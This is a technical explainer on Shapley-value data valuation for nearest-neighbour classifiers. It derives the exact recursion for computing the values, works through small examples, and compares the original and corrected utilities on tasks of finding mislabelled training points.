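# Data valuation for nearest-neighbour classifiers: computing Shapley values quickly and finding the training points that help or harm

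## What it means to put a value on a training point

Data valuation gives each training example a score for how much it contributes to a model's performance. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Some examples improve the model, some make no difference, and others make it worse, often because someone mislabelled them. An engineer can use the scores to inspect the most suspicious examples first, remove the harmful ones, or look for more data like the useful ones. The scores can also be used to divide the money when a buyer pays for a model trained on many people's data.

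The usual rule for valuing training points is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who cooperate in a game. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central concept of cooperative game theory, with uses in economic and political models. Two groups applied it to machine learning within a few months of each other, treating training examples as the players and model performance as the winnings: Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Exact values are normally infeasible to compute, but *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) later showed that for nearest-neighbour classifiers they take little more work than sorting a list.

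### Nearest neighbours and the utility function

K-nearest neighbours (KNN) is one of the simplest classifiers. Its training consists of storing the labelled examples, called training points. To classify a new input, it measures the distance from that input to every training point and takes a vote among the labels of the K closest. If K = 5 and four of the five emails most similar to a new one are labelled "spam", the classifier puts the probability of spam at 4/5. With K = 1, it copies the label of the closest point.

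Judging a classifier takes labelled examples that it has not stored. These are the validation points (the 2019 papers say "test points"). For a single validation point, Jia and colleagues score a KNN classifier by the share of its K votes that go to the correct label:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{\alpha_k(S)} = y_{\text{val}}\,\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of training points the classifier has stored, $\alpha_k(S)$ is the $k$-th closest point in $S$ to the validation point, and the bracketed term is 1 if the label of $\alpha_k(S)$ matches the validation point's label and 0 otherwise. The divisor stays K even when $S$ has fewer than K points, so an empty training set scores zero. The score for a whole validation set is the average of the scores for its points.

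A function like $v$, which assigns a score to every subset of the training set, is called a utility function. For most models it has two parts: a learning algorithm that turns the subset into a model, and a metric, such as accuracy, that grades the model on the validation set. It must score even subsets that nobody would train on, which can be awkward. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a least-squares regression with 100 input variables. With fewer than 100 records, the fit has no unique solution, so the analyst must decide how to score such a subset. That decision changes how credit is divided among the training points without changing the final model. KNN mostly avoids this problem because even a single stored point gives a working classifier.

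### From leave-one-out to the Shapley value

The marginal contribution of point $i$ to a subset $S$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins $S$, or $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Every method in this section reduces a point's many marginal contributions to one number.

The most obvious way to value a training point $i$ is to compare the classifier's performance $v$ when trained on the full set $D$ with its performance when trained without $i$. The difference, $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$, is called the leave-one-out value. It shows the effect of deleting that point alone, but it can badly understate what the point contributes. For example, suppose K = 1 and the training set consists of two identical points, both with the right label for the validation point. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still gives the right prediction, so both have a leave-one-out value of zero, even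 though deleting both would leave the classifier with no training data.

Shapley's remedy is to look at smaller training sets as well. Imagine that the points arrive one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in utility at the moment of its arrival. The Shapley value of a point is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\,v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\,\right]$$

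where $N$ is the number of training points, $\pi$ runs over their $N!$ orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of points that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. Each of the identical twins now gets 1/2: whichever comes first earns 1, the other earns 0, and each comes first half the time.

A case with a bad label shows where negative values come from. Keep K = 1 and one validation point, and let the nearer of two training points have the wrong label and the farther one the right label. On its own, the far point gives a correct prediction and a utility of 1. The near point alone gives 0. Together they also give 0, because the near point is the one whose label the classifier copies. There are two orders to average over:

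| Order of arrival | Credit to the near point (wrong label) | Credit to the far point (right label) |
|---|---|---|
| Near, then far | 0 | 0 |
| Far, then near | −1 | +1 |
| Average | −1/2 | +1/2 |

Adding the near point makes a correct prediction wrong in one of the two orders and never produces a correct prediction, so its value is negative. Leave-one-out gives the near point −1 and the far point 0. It identifies the harmful point but gives the helpful one no credit, because the far point doesn't affect the prediction when the near point is present.

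The same quantity has a second form, as an average over subset sizes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\mu_i(k)$$

Here $\mu_i(k)$ is the average marginal contribution of point $i$ to the $\binom{N-1}{k}$ subsets that contain exactly $k$ of the other points.

The two agree because point $i$ is equally likely to land in any of the $N$ positions in a random order. The number of points ahead of it is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to $N-1$, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. So the Shapley value averages the marginal contributions within each subset size, then averages over the sizes. With three training points, the empty set gets weight 1/3, each of the two single-point sets gets 1/6, and the pair gets 1/3. Diehl and Wilson write leave-one-out in the same form, with all the weight on the largest subset.

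### Why this average and not another

The standard case for the Shapley value rests on four properties. Efficiency means that the values of all the points add up to the utility of the full training set (less the utility of the empty set, which is zero here). In the two-point case they add up to zero, the score of a classifier that gets its only validation point wrong. Symmetry means that two points with the same effect on every subset get the same value. The null player property means that a point that never changes the utility of any subset gets zero. Additivity means that if the utility is the sum of two scores, each point's value is the sum of its values under the two. For KNN, additivity makes it possible to compute values for each validation point separately and then average them.

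Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. (The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value* gives the axioms as Shapley stated them, with efficiency and the null player combined into one.) Efficiency is more important to that proof than the 2019 literature sometimes suggests. Leave-one-out has the other three properties, and so does every other rule that averages marginal contributions with fixed weights for each subset size, a family known as semivalues. In the first version of their paper, Ghorbani and Zou listed those three as their conditions for an equitable valuation but wrongly wrote that leave-one-out does not meet them. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) correctly says that relaxing efficiency admits leave-one-out and the rest of the family. The leave-one-out values of −1 and 0 above violate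 efficiency because they add up to −1, while the utility to share out is 0.

Efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the total, is important when the values are used to divide a sum of money. Finding bad labels requires only a good ranking of the training points, so efficiency matters little in itself for that purpose. The case for using the Shapley value instead of a related measure then has to rest on how well it finds the bad labels.

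### What "task-specific" means

In the two-point case, the near point has a value of −1/2 with respect to one validation point. If we add a second validation point with the other label in almost the same place, the ranking by distance stays the same. For the second validation point, the near point's label is right and the far point's is wrong, so their values are 1 and 0. Averaged over both validation points, each training point has a value of 1/4, even though the training data hasn't changed.

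A training point's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric, the validation set and the rest of the training data, which is what "task-specific" means in the title of the nearest-neighbour paper. Ghorbani and Zou stated explicitly that they were not assigning data a universal value, and they considered this dependence desirable. For example, a patient's record may matter a good deal for predicting who gets heart disease and much less for predicting the age at which it starts.

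One of their experiments shows how a negative value can arise without anyone making a mistake. They valued the patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting three cancers, treating each centre as a single player. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest single predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but among the Nottingham patients they found no significant difference in age between those with a diagnosis and those without. They hypothesised that the centre's patients differed from the general population. If so, the records may have been accurate and still have pulled the model away from the pattern that held elsewhere.

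Two reasonable metrics for grading the same classifier can rank its training points very differently by value. Tamine and colleagues computed Shapley values twice for each of eight public datasets, once with accuracy as the metric and once with F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On a breast cancer dataset the correlation was 0.95, so the rankings were nearly the same. On a credit dataset it was −0.47, so points near the top under one metric tended to rank low under the other.

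Changing only the validation set can also shift the values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the inputs of the validation points. The noise changed which training points were the nearest neighbours, and the KNN values shrank towards zero. They conclude that Shapley values are "not purely intrinsic properties" of the training data. This follows from the definition, but the experiment also shows that the shift has a consistent direction.

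### The cost of computing it

A set of $N$ points has $2^N$ subsets, and the exact formula uses the utility of every one. That is about a million subsets for 20 points and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. For most kinds of model, computing the utility of a subset requires training a new model.

The standard way around this is Monte Carlo estimation, which works directly from the definition by orders. One shuffles the training points, adds them one by one, retrains and rescores after each addition, and writes down the change in utility as that point's credit. After $T$ shuffles, a point's estimated value is the average of its $T$ credits. The estimate is unbiased, and it gets more precise as $T$ grows. According to a bound that Jia and colleagues quote, the number of orders that suffices to bring all $N$ estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

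$$T = \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

where $r$ is the width of the range in which the marginal contributions lie. If the utility is accuracy, a single point can in principle change it by anything from −1 to +1, so $r = 2$. For 1,000 training points, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 212,000 orders, or 212 million trained models. Even that precision is poor. The values add up to at most 1, so the average value is at most 0.001, a tenth of the permitted error.

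The bound covers the worst case, and in practice the averages usually settle much sooner. Ghorbani and Zou also shorten each pass. Late in an order, one more training point barely changes the model, so they stop once the score is close enough to that of the full training set and give the remaining points zero credit in that pass. They base the threshold on how much a single model's score varies when the validation points are resampled, reasoning that any smaller difference is noise. Jia and colleagues instead score random subsets and use each score to learn about all the points at once. To keep the combined error over all the points below a fixed level, their method needs a number of trained models that grows as $N(\log N)^2$, compared with $N^2 \log N$ for order sampling. For 1,000 points, ignoring constant factors, that is 48,000 models compared with 6.9 million. Even so, Wang and Jia (2023),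 in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, estimate that Monte Carlo methods in general still need at least thousands of utility evaluations.

KNN has no training step to repeat, so each evaluation takes little compute, though each subset still requires a new search for the nearest neighbours. More usefully, a training point can affect a prediction only if it is among the K closest points in the subset. This restriction lets Jia and colleagues compute every value exactly, without sampling.

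## Computing exact values for a nearest-neighbour classifier

Take one validation point and number the training points by their distance from it, so that point 1 is the nearest and point $N$ the farthest. Let $c_i$ be 1 if point $i$ has the same label as the validation point and 0 if it has a different one. Jia and colleagues proved that the Shapley values for this validation point satisfy

$$\phi_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

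The second equation gives each point's value from the value of the next point farther out, so the calculation starts at the far end and moves inwards:

1. Measure the distance from the validation point to every training point, and sort the training points by distance.
2. Give the farthest point the value $1/N$ if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Move inwards one point at a time. If the new point and the previous one are both right or both wrong, copy the value. If the new point is right and the previous one wrong, add $1/K$ when $i \le K$ or $1/i$ when $i > K$. If the new point is wrong and the previous one right, subtract the same amount.
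4. Repeat for every validation point, and average each training point's values.

"Right" here means only that a label matches the validation point's label. When the validation point is a photo of a dog, a correctly labelled photo of a fish has the "wrong" label. The averaging in step 4 usually corrects for this, because the fish photo is normally far from the dog photos, where it does little harm, and close to other fish photos, where its matching label gives it a positive value. A fish photo labelled "dog" tends to get a low value because the validation points closest to it have a different label.

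Sorting takes a number of operations proportional to $N \log N$, and the pass in step 3 takes about $N$ more, so the running time is $O(N \log N)$ per validation point. A larger K doesn't increase this time, because K affects only the size of the steps. For 1,000 training points, the sort takes roughly 10,000 comparisons and the recursion takes 999 steps. In practice, computing the distances often takes longer than sorting them. If each input consists of 2,048 numbers, computing a single distance takes thousands of operations, while sorting a million points takes about 20 comparisons per point.

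The starting value $c_N/N$ assumes at least K training points. Wang and Jia give a version without that assumption, in which the farthest point gets $c_N/\max(K,N)$ and the rest of the recursion stays the same.

### An example with four points

Let K = 2, and let the labels of four training points be right, wrong, right and wrong, from nearest to farthest. When all four are present, points 1 and 2 do the voting, so the utility is 1/2. Starting from the far end, the recursion gives:

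| Point | Label | Calculation | Shapley value | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wrong | 0/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 + 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | 1/3 − 1/2 × 2/2 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| 1 | right | −1/6 + 1/2 × 1/1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 1/2, the utility of the full set. As in the earlier two-point case, leave-one-out finds the harmful point but gives no credit to the helpful ones. Deleting point 1 doesn't change the utility, because point 3 votes in its place and is also right. Deleting point 3 doesn't change it either, because point 3 has no vote in the full set.

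Leave-one-out has this weakness at any size. Deleting one of the K nearest points passes its vote to point $K+1$, so the deleted point's leave-one-out value is $(c_i - c_{K+1})/K$, and every point beyond the K nearest gets exactly zero. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, show the effect on a small two-dimensional dataset with K = 5, where the utility is 1 if the winning class is right and 0 otherwise. Only three training points had a non-zero leave-one-out value. After the researchers added a copy of every training point, none of them did, while most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero.

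Point 4 has a value of zero even though its label is wrong. Because it is the farthest point, it can vote only when fewer than K other points are present. Its wrong vote then does not lower the score, because the original utility divides by K even when there are fewer than K voters. The corrected utility divides by the number of neighbours present, so a wrong vote can lower the score.

The recursion also assumes that no two training points are equally far from the validation point. Ties are common in data with few distinct input values, and their order in the sort can change the points' values. Suppose K = 1 and the training set is two points with identical inputs but conflicting labels. If the correctly labelled point is sorted first, it gets a value of 1 and the other gets 0. If it is sorted second, it gets 1/2 and the other gets −1/2. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest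 Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) breaks ties by the points' position in the dataset, which is arbitrary but gives the same answer every time.

### Why the recursion is correct

The proof computes only the farthest point's value directly from the definition of the Shapley value. For every other point, it derives the difference between that point's value and the value of the next farther point.

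It begins with a lemma that holds for any utility function and any two training points $i$ and $j$:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{N-2}{|S|}^{-1}\left[\,v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\,\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average effect of having $i$ in the training set instead of $j$. As in the Shapley value, the average is first over the subsets of each size and then over the sizes, which here run from 0 to $N-2$.

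To derive the lemma, write $w_k = k!\,(N-k-1)!/N!$ for the weight that the Shapley value gives to a subset of size $k$. Point $i$ can join subsets that contain $j$ and subsets that don't. So for each subset $S$ of size $k$ that contains neither point, $\phi_i$ includes two terms:

$$w_k\left[\,v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\,\right] + w_{k+1}\left[\,v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\,\right]$$

The value $\phi_j$ includes the same two terms with $i$ and $j$ exchanged. When we subtract $\phi_j$ from $\phi_i$, $v(S)$ and $v(S\cup\{i,j\})$ cancel, which leaves $(w_k + w_{k+1})\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\right]$. The two weights sum to $k!\,(N-k-2)!/(N-1)!$, the weight in the lemma.

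Now apply the lemma to points $i$ and $i+1$, which are next to each other in the ranking. Let $S$ be any subset of the other points, and let $m$ be the number of points in $S$ that are nearer than $i$. Since no training point lies between $i$ and $i+1$, the same $m$ points are nearer than $i+1$. If $m$ is at least K, nearer points hold all K votes, and it makes no difference which of the two joins. If $m$ is less than K, whichever one joins becomes the $(m+1)$-th nearest point and gets a vote, and all the other votes belong to the same points either way. So

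$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{i+1\}) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K} & \text{if } m < K\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } m \ge K\end{cases}$$

It doesn't matter whether $S$ already has K voters. Lyu and Peng treat the two cases separately in their proof. A new point joins the voters if there are fewer than K, and otherwise replaces the farthest voter. In the second case, $i$ and $i+1$ would replace the same point, so its label cancels when we take the difference.

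Jia and colleagues word this step loosely in the body of their paper, writing that $i \le K$ whenever the exchange matters. The condition should use the point's rank within the subset, not its rank in the full training set. In the four-point example, point 3 ranks third and K is 2, yet it gets a vote in every subset that lacks point 1 or point 2. If exchanges beyond rank K never mattered, point 3 would have a value of 0, the same as point 4, instead of 1/3. The calculation that follows uses the correct condition, and an appendix states it explicitly, so the theorem is unaffected.

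We still need to find the share of subsets, under the lemma's weights, that contain fewer than K of the $i-1$ nearer points. This share is $\min(K,i)/i$. We can show this by shuffling the other $N-2$ points together with a marker and letting $S$ be the set of points ahead of the marker. Every subset size is then equally likely, and so is every subset of a given size, as the lemma requires. Among the marker and the $i-1$ nearer points, the marker is equally likely to be in any of $i$ positions, so the number of nearer points ahead of it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $i-1$. Of these $i$ numbers, $\min(K,i)$ are below K.

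Jia and colleagues get the same result by algebra. There are $\binom{i-1}{m}\binom{N-i-1}{j}$ subsets with $m$ nearer and $j$ farther points, and the lemma divides each one's contribution by $\binom{N-2}{m+j}$. They use the identity

$$\sum_{j=0}^{b}\frac{\binom{a}{m}\binom{b}{j}}{\binom{a+b}{m+j}} = \frac{a+b+1}{a+1}$$

With $a = i-1$ and $b = N-i-1$, the sum is $(N-1)/i$ for every $m$. Adding this over the $\min(K,i)$ values of $m$ below $K$ and dividing by $N-1$ gives $\min(K,i)/i$ again. Multiplying this share by $(c_i - c_{i+1})/K$ gives the step in the recursion.

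The starting value is that of the farthest point. All the other points are nearer, so it gets a vote only when added to a subset of fewer than $K$ points, where it adds $c_N/K$ to the utility without displacing another point. The Shapley value gives equal weight to the $N$ possible subset sizes, from 0 to $N-1$, and $K$ of them are below $K$. So $\phi_N = \frac{K}{N}\cdot\frac{c_N}{K} = \frac{c_N}{N}$.

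### Piecewise utility difference

The proof works because exchanging two adjacent points has the same effect in every subset where it has any effect, and because those subsets are easy to count. Jia and colleagues define a more general property, which they call piecewise utility difference. A utility has it if, for any points $i$ and $j$, the subsets fall into $T$ groups $\mathcal{S}_1,\dots,\mathcal{S}_T$ such that

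$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^{(t)}\,\mathbf{1}[S \in \mathcal{S}_t]$$

where each $C_{ij}^{(t)}$ is a constant. Putting this into the lemma gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^{(t)} \sum_{k=0}^{N-2}\frac{\left|\{S \in \mathcal{S}_t : |S| = k\}\right|}{\binom{N-2}{k}}$$

One now only has to count how many subsets of each size belong to each group, instead of evaluating the utility of each subset.

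The property is useful when there are few groups and they are easy to count. Adjacent points in the KNN classifier need only one group, the subsets with fewer than K nearer points. KNN regression, which predicts a number by averaging the neighbours' values, needs $N-1$ groups. Weighted KNN, where nearer neighbours get larger votes, needs roughly one group for every possible set of nearest neighbours.

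The shortcut depends on both the utility and the classifier. Jia and colleagues score the classifier by its share of correct votes, so replacing a wrong vote with a correct one always adds $1/K$. If the utility were 1 for a correct majority and 0 otherwise, this would matter only when the remaining votes were almost evenly split. Counting the subsets where that happens requires tracking their labels as well as their distances. With a model such as logistic regression, one training point can shift the whole decision boundary by an amount that depends on all the other points. In 2023, Wang and Jia wrote that they knew of no commonly used model other than KNN with an efficient method for computing exact values.

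### The values in explicit form

Beyond the K nearest points, the K in the recursion cancels, and each step becomes $(c_i - c_{i+1})/i$. Adding the steps from the far end in to point $i$ gives, for $i \ge K$,

$$\phi_i = \frac{c_N}{N} + \sum_{l=i}^{N-1}\frac{c_l - c_{l+1}}{l} = \frac{c_i}{i} - \sum_{l=i+1}^{N}\frac{c_l}{l(l-1)}$$

Collecting the terms for each label gives the second form. Every $c_l$ beyond point $i$ appears once with the factor $1/l$ and once with $-1/(l-1)$, which add up to $-1/(l(l-1))$. For points nearer than rank $K$, the first term is $c_i/K$ and the sum starts at $K+1$.

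Both terms have a simple meaning if we picture the training points arriving in random order. Point $l$ gets a vote on arrival if fewer than $K$ of the nearer points have already arrived. For $l \ge K$ this happens with probability $K/l$. The vote adds $c_l/K$ to the utility, so point $l$ gains $c_l/l$ on average. If $l > K$, point $l$ later loses any vote it got, because at least $K$ nearer points eventually arrive. The $c_l/K$ it had added is then subtracted from the contribution of the point that displaces it. Each of the $l-1$ nearer points is equally likely to displace it, which reduces the value of each by $c_l/(l(l-1))$ on average.

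In the four-point example, point 2 has a wrong label, so its own vote adds nothing. It replaces point 3 whenever it arrives after both point 1 and point 3, which happens in a third of all orders. Each replacement removes a correct vote worth 1/2, so point 2's value is −1/6. The same reasoning explains why the values add up to the full utility. A correct label at rank $l$ beyond K raises its own point's value by $1/l$ and lowers the combined value of the nearer points by $1/l$, so the sum of all the values depends only on the K nearest labels.

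A point's value, then, depends on its own label and on the labels farther out, but not on the labels of nearer points. Let $r_i$ be the share of right labels among the points beyond $i$, weighted by $1/(l(l-1))$ so that the closest of them count most. For $i$ from K up to $N-1$, the formula becomes

$$\phi_i = \frac{c_i - r_i}{i} + \frac{r_i}{N}$$

The first term compares the point's label with the labels that could replace it. Suppose there are 1,000 training points, K is 5, and half of the more distant points have the right label. At rank 10, a point with the right label has a value of 0.0505, and one with a wrong label has a value of −0.0495. At rank 500, the values are 0.0015 and −0.0005.

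The value of a point at rank $i \ge K$ lies between $-(1/i - 1/N)$ and $1/i$, so influence fades as $1/i$. Because of this bound, a computation can stop after the nearest points and still limit the error. But $1/i$ fades slowly, and many small values can add up substantially. When Zhang and colleagues added a cluster of randomly labelled points in a distant corner of their two-dimensional dataset, the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25%.

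They used a utility based on the winning class, but the explicit formula shows the same effect when the utility is the share of correct votes. Suppose a batch of new points is farther from the validation point than all the existing ones and makes up a fraction $f$ of the enlarged training set. Suppose also that a share $p$ of the batch has the same label as the validation point, and that these points are spread evenly through the batch. If there are at least K existing points, the new ones never vote in the full classifier. Their values still add up to $pf$, and the total value of the existing points falls by that amount. For example, if the batch doubles the training set and half its labels match by chance, its total value is 0.25, when the utility can be at most 1. This matters mainly when the values are used to divide money.

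The values depend only on how the training points rank by distance, and adjacent points that are both right or both wrong get the same value. If every label is right, $r_i$ is 1 and every point gets $1/N$. That is reasonable, since any $K$ of the points would give a perfect prediction, but the values then can't identify the most typical examples or the ones closest to the validation point. Among the $K+1$ nearest points, all those with right labels have the same value even when wrong labels come between them, which is why points 1 and 3 both get 1/3 in the example. Jia and colleagues mention as a caveat that the values don't distinguish between neighbouring points with the same label. Averaging over many validation points separates some of the tied values, because each validation point ranks the training points differently.

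Averaging can also give one class lower values than another even when every label is correct. Jia and colleagues valued 1,800 photos of dogs and fish with K = 3 and found that the dogs tended to have higher values. For the test photos that the classifier got wrong, most of the misleading neighbours were fish. The training fish were closer to the test dogs than the training dogs were to the test fish, so the training fish were more often near a validation point with a different label.

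### Exact values and Monte Carlo estimates

Jia and colleagues checked the theorem on 1,000 training points and 100 test points from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They computed the values with the recursion and also estimated them by Monte Carlo sampling of random orders. The estimates converged to the exact values as the number of sampled orders grew.

They also compared running times on training sets of various sizes, made by resampling MNIST. On 2019 hardware, the exact algorithm was up to three orders of magnitude faster than Monte Carlo sampling. They allowed sampling a generous error of 0.1 in each value. For a single validation point, no value at rank 10 or beyond can exceed 0.1 in size, so setting all of those values to zero would stay within the limit. Making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many sampled orders, while the exact algorithm's running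 time stays the same.

Their earlier method, which estimates the values of all the points together from the scores of random subsets, did worse than sampling random orders of the points. With 1,000 training points, it hadn't finished after four hours. It is designed for models that need retraining from scratch. A KNN classifier needs only a small update to its list of nearest neighbours when a point is added, which makes sampling by orders faster.

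On a server, they timed the exact algorithm on three sets of photos, averaging over 100 test points:

| Training set | Training points | Seconds per test point, K = 1 | Seconds per test point, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | about 1 million | 11.34 | 12.57 |
| Yahoo Flickr sample | 10 million | 203.43 | 200.06 |

K has almost no effect on the running time, as the algorithm implies. The number of validation points matters much more. At these speeds, processing 1,000 of them one after another would take 13 minutes on CIFAR-10, a little over three hours on ImageNet and more than two days on the Flickr photos.

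Seven years later, Lyu and Peng still give $O(N \log N)$ as the running time for exact values with unweighted KNN. They also made a more demanding comparison with Monte Carlo sampling, using their own exact algorithm for weighted KNN regression. They gave both methods the same computing time and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. With 10 validation points, the correlation fell from 0.93 for 150 training points to 0.34 for 100,000. With 100 validation points, it was higher but still fell to 0.64 for the largest training sets. They also ran the sampler twice, with 3,000 orders each time, and compared the top 10% of points in the two runs. Depending on the size of the training set, between 11% and 62% of one run's top points were missing from the other's.

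A rough calculation for the unweighted classifier suggests why sampling works poorly for large training sets. For a single validation point, a training point at rank $i$ beyond K votes in only $K/i$ of the random orders, and its credit in each of those is $1/K$, 0 or $-1/K$. The standard deviation of its credit can be as large as $1/\sqrt{Ki}$, while its value is at most $1/i$ in size. Reducing the random error to the largest value the point could have can take about $i/K$ orders, or 20,000 for rank 100,000 and K = 5.

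A more accurate ranking did not always lead to better results. Lyu and Peng altered the target values of 10% of the training points and detected these points equally well with Monte Carlo estimates and exact values. They also found no clear difference between the two when they removed the most or least valuable points and refitted the model. With unweighted KNN, there is still little reason to accept the noise in Monte Carlo estimates, because computing the exact values takes only a sort and one pass through the data.

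## Choosing the utility, the validation set and K

The recursion is exact, but an analyst first has to choose how to score small subsets of the training data, which validation points to use, how many neighbours vote and how to measure distance. Each choice can change the Shapley values, and some can change their signs.

### Scoring subsets with fewer than K points

The original utility always divides the number of correct votes by K. Suppose K = 5 and the training set is a single email with the right label. The only vote is correct, so the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1, but the original utility is 1/5. Jia and colleagues justify their utility as the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. Wang and Jia point out that this is true only for subsets of at least K points. Their corrected utility divides by the number of neighbours present and scores the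 empty set as a random guess among the $C$ classes:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{C} & |S| = 0\\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{\min(K,|S|)}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{\alpha_k(S)} = y_{\text{val}}\,\right] & |S| > 0\end{cases}$$

The two utilities agree on every subset of at least K points, so they give the final classifier the same score. They can differ only on the K smallest subset sizes, which have a combined weight of $K/N$ in the Shapley value. This weight is tiny for a large training set, but the average value is also tiny, at most $1/N$.

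The corrected values also follow a recursion. Let $q$ be the share of right labels among all the points except the farthest, and let $h = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$, which is zero when K = 1. With the terms of Wang and Jia's formula collected, the values for a training set of at least K points are

$$\phi_N = \frac{1}{N}\left[\,c_N - \frac{1}{C} + h\,(c_N - q)\right], \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + (c_i - c_{i+1})\left[\frac{\min(K,i)}{K\,i} + \frac{h}{N-1}\right]$$

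The running time is still $O(N \log N)$ per validation point. (For a training set smaller than K, the theorem in the note has one term too many in its sum, but the proof has the right version.)

Each step is larger than in the original recursion by $h/(N-1)$, because a vote counts for more in a small subset. When either point $i$ or point $i+1$ joins a subset of $j < K$ other points, its vote now counts for $1/(j+1)$ instead of $1/K$. The lemma behind the original proof gives each subset size a weight of $1/(N-1)$, and adding up the weighted differences for $j = 0$ to $K-1$ gives $h/(N-1)$.

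The starting value has a similar explanation. When the farthest point joins the empty set, it changes the utility from $1/C$ to $c_N$. When it joins a subset of $j$ points, with $j$ between 1 and $K-1$, it changes the share of correct votes by an average of $(c_N - q)/(j+1)$. It has no vote when it joins a subset of $K$ or more points.

In the earlier example, K was 2 and the labels of the four training points were right, wrong, right and wrong, from nearest to farthest. With two classes, $h$ is 1/2 and each step grows by 1/6:

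| Point | Label | Original value | Calculation with the corrected utility | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wrong | 0 | 1/4 × [0 − 1/2 + 1/2 × (0 − 2/3)] | −5/24 |
| 3 | right | 8/24 | −5/24 + (1/3 + 1/6) | 7/24 |
| 2 | wrong | −4/24 | 7/24 − (1/2 + 1/6) | −9/24 |
| 1 | right | 8/24 | −9/24 + (1/2 + 1/6) | 7/24 |

The farthest point had a value of zero despite its wrong label, but its value is now clearly negative. Part of the drop, −1/8, comes from the quarter of orders in which it is added first and replaces a random guess, which scores 1/2, with a wrong answer. The rest, −1/12, comes from the sixth of orders in which it is added second, just after point 1 or point 3, and cuts the share of correct votes from 1 to 1/2.

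The corrected values add up to zero because the full set and the empty set both have a utility of 1/2, so the classifier does no better than a guess on this validation point.

### What the sign of a value means

Each point comes first in $1/N$ of the orders, so raising the empty set's score by $c$ lowers every value by $c/N$. The ranking stays the same, but signs can change. If all four labels in the example were wrong, each point's value would be −1/8 when the empty set's score is 1/2, and 0 when it is 0.

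Researchers assign different scores to the empty set. Zhang and colleagues use $1/C$ for a soft-label classifier, which outputs each class's share of the votes, and 0 for a hard-label classifier, which outputs only the winning class. A negative value therefore doesn't by itself show that a point is harmful. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) proposes moving the zero point by reducing the influence of small subsets. This matters when deciding which points to remove.

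### Whether the correction changes the ranking

Comparing the two recursions gives a simple relation between the values:

$$\phi_i^{\text{corrected}} = \phi_i^{\text{original}} + \frac{h}{N-1}\,(c_i - \bar{c}) - \frac{1}{CN}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the share of right labels in the whole training set. When we average over the validation set, $c_i$ becomes the share of validation points that have the same label as point $i$. All training points with the same label therefore move by the same amount, so the correction never changes the ranking within a class. If the validation set has equally many points from each class, it doesn't change the ranking between classes either.

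This helps explain Wang and Jia's experimental results. They flipped 10% of the training labels in each of 13 datasets, computed both kinds of value with K = 5, and marked the lowest-valued 10% of points as mislabelled. The F1 scores were equal on six datasets and slightly higher with the corrected utility on seven. The largest gain was on Pol, from 0.685 to 0.70. All the F1 scores are multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with 200 flipped labels per dataset, so the gain on Pol may amount to three more labels found.

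Wang and Jia also tried a rule that doesn't require knowing how many labels are wrong. It divides the values into two clusters and marks every point below the centre of the lower cluster. With this rule, the corrected utility scored the same on five datasets and higher on eight, with the largest gain on CPU, from 0.57 to 0.604. They had balanced the two classes in ten of the 13 datasets, so the relation above predicts almost identical rankings. The better argument for the corrected utility is that it measures what the classifier would do with a small training set.

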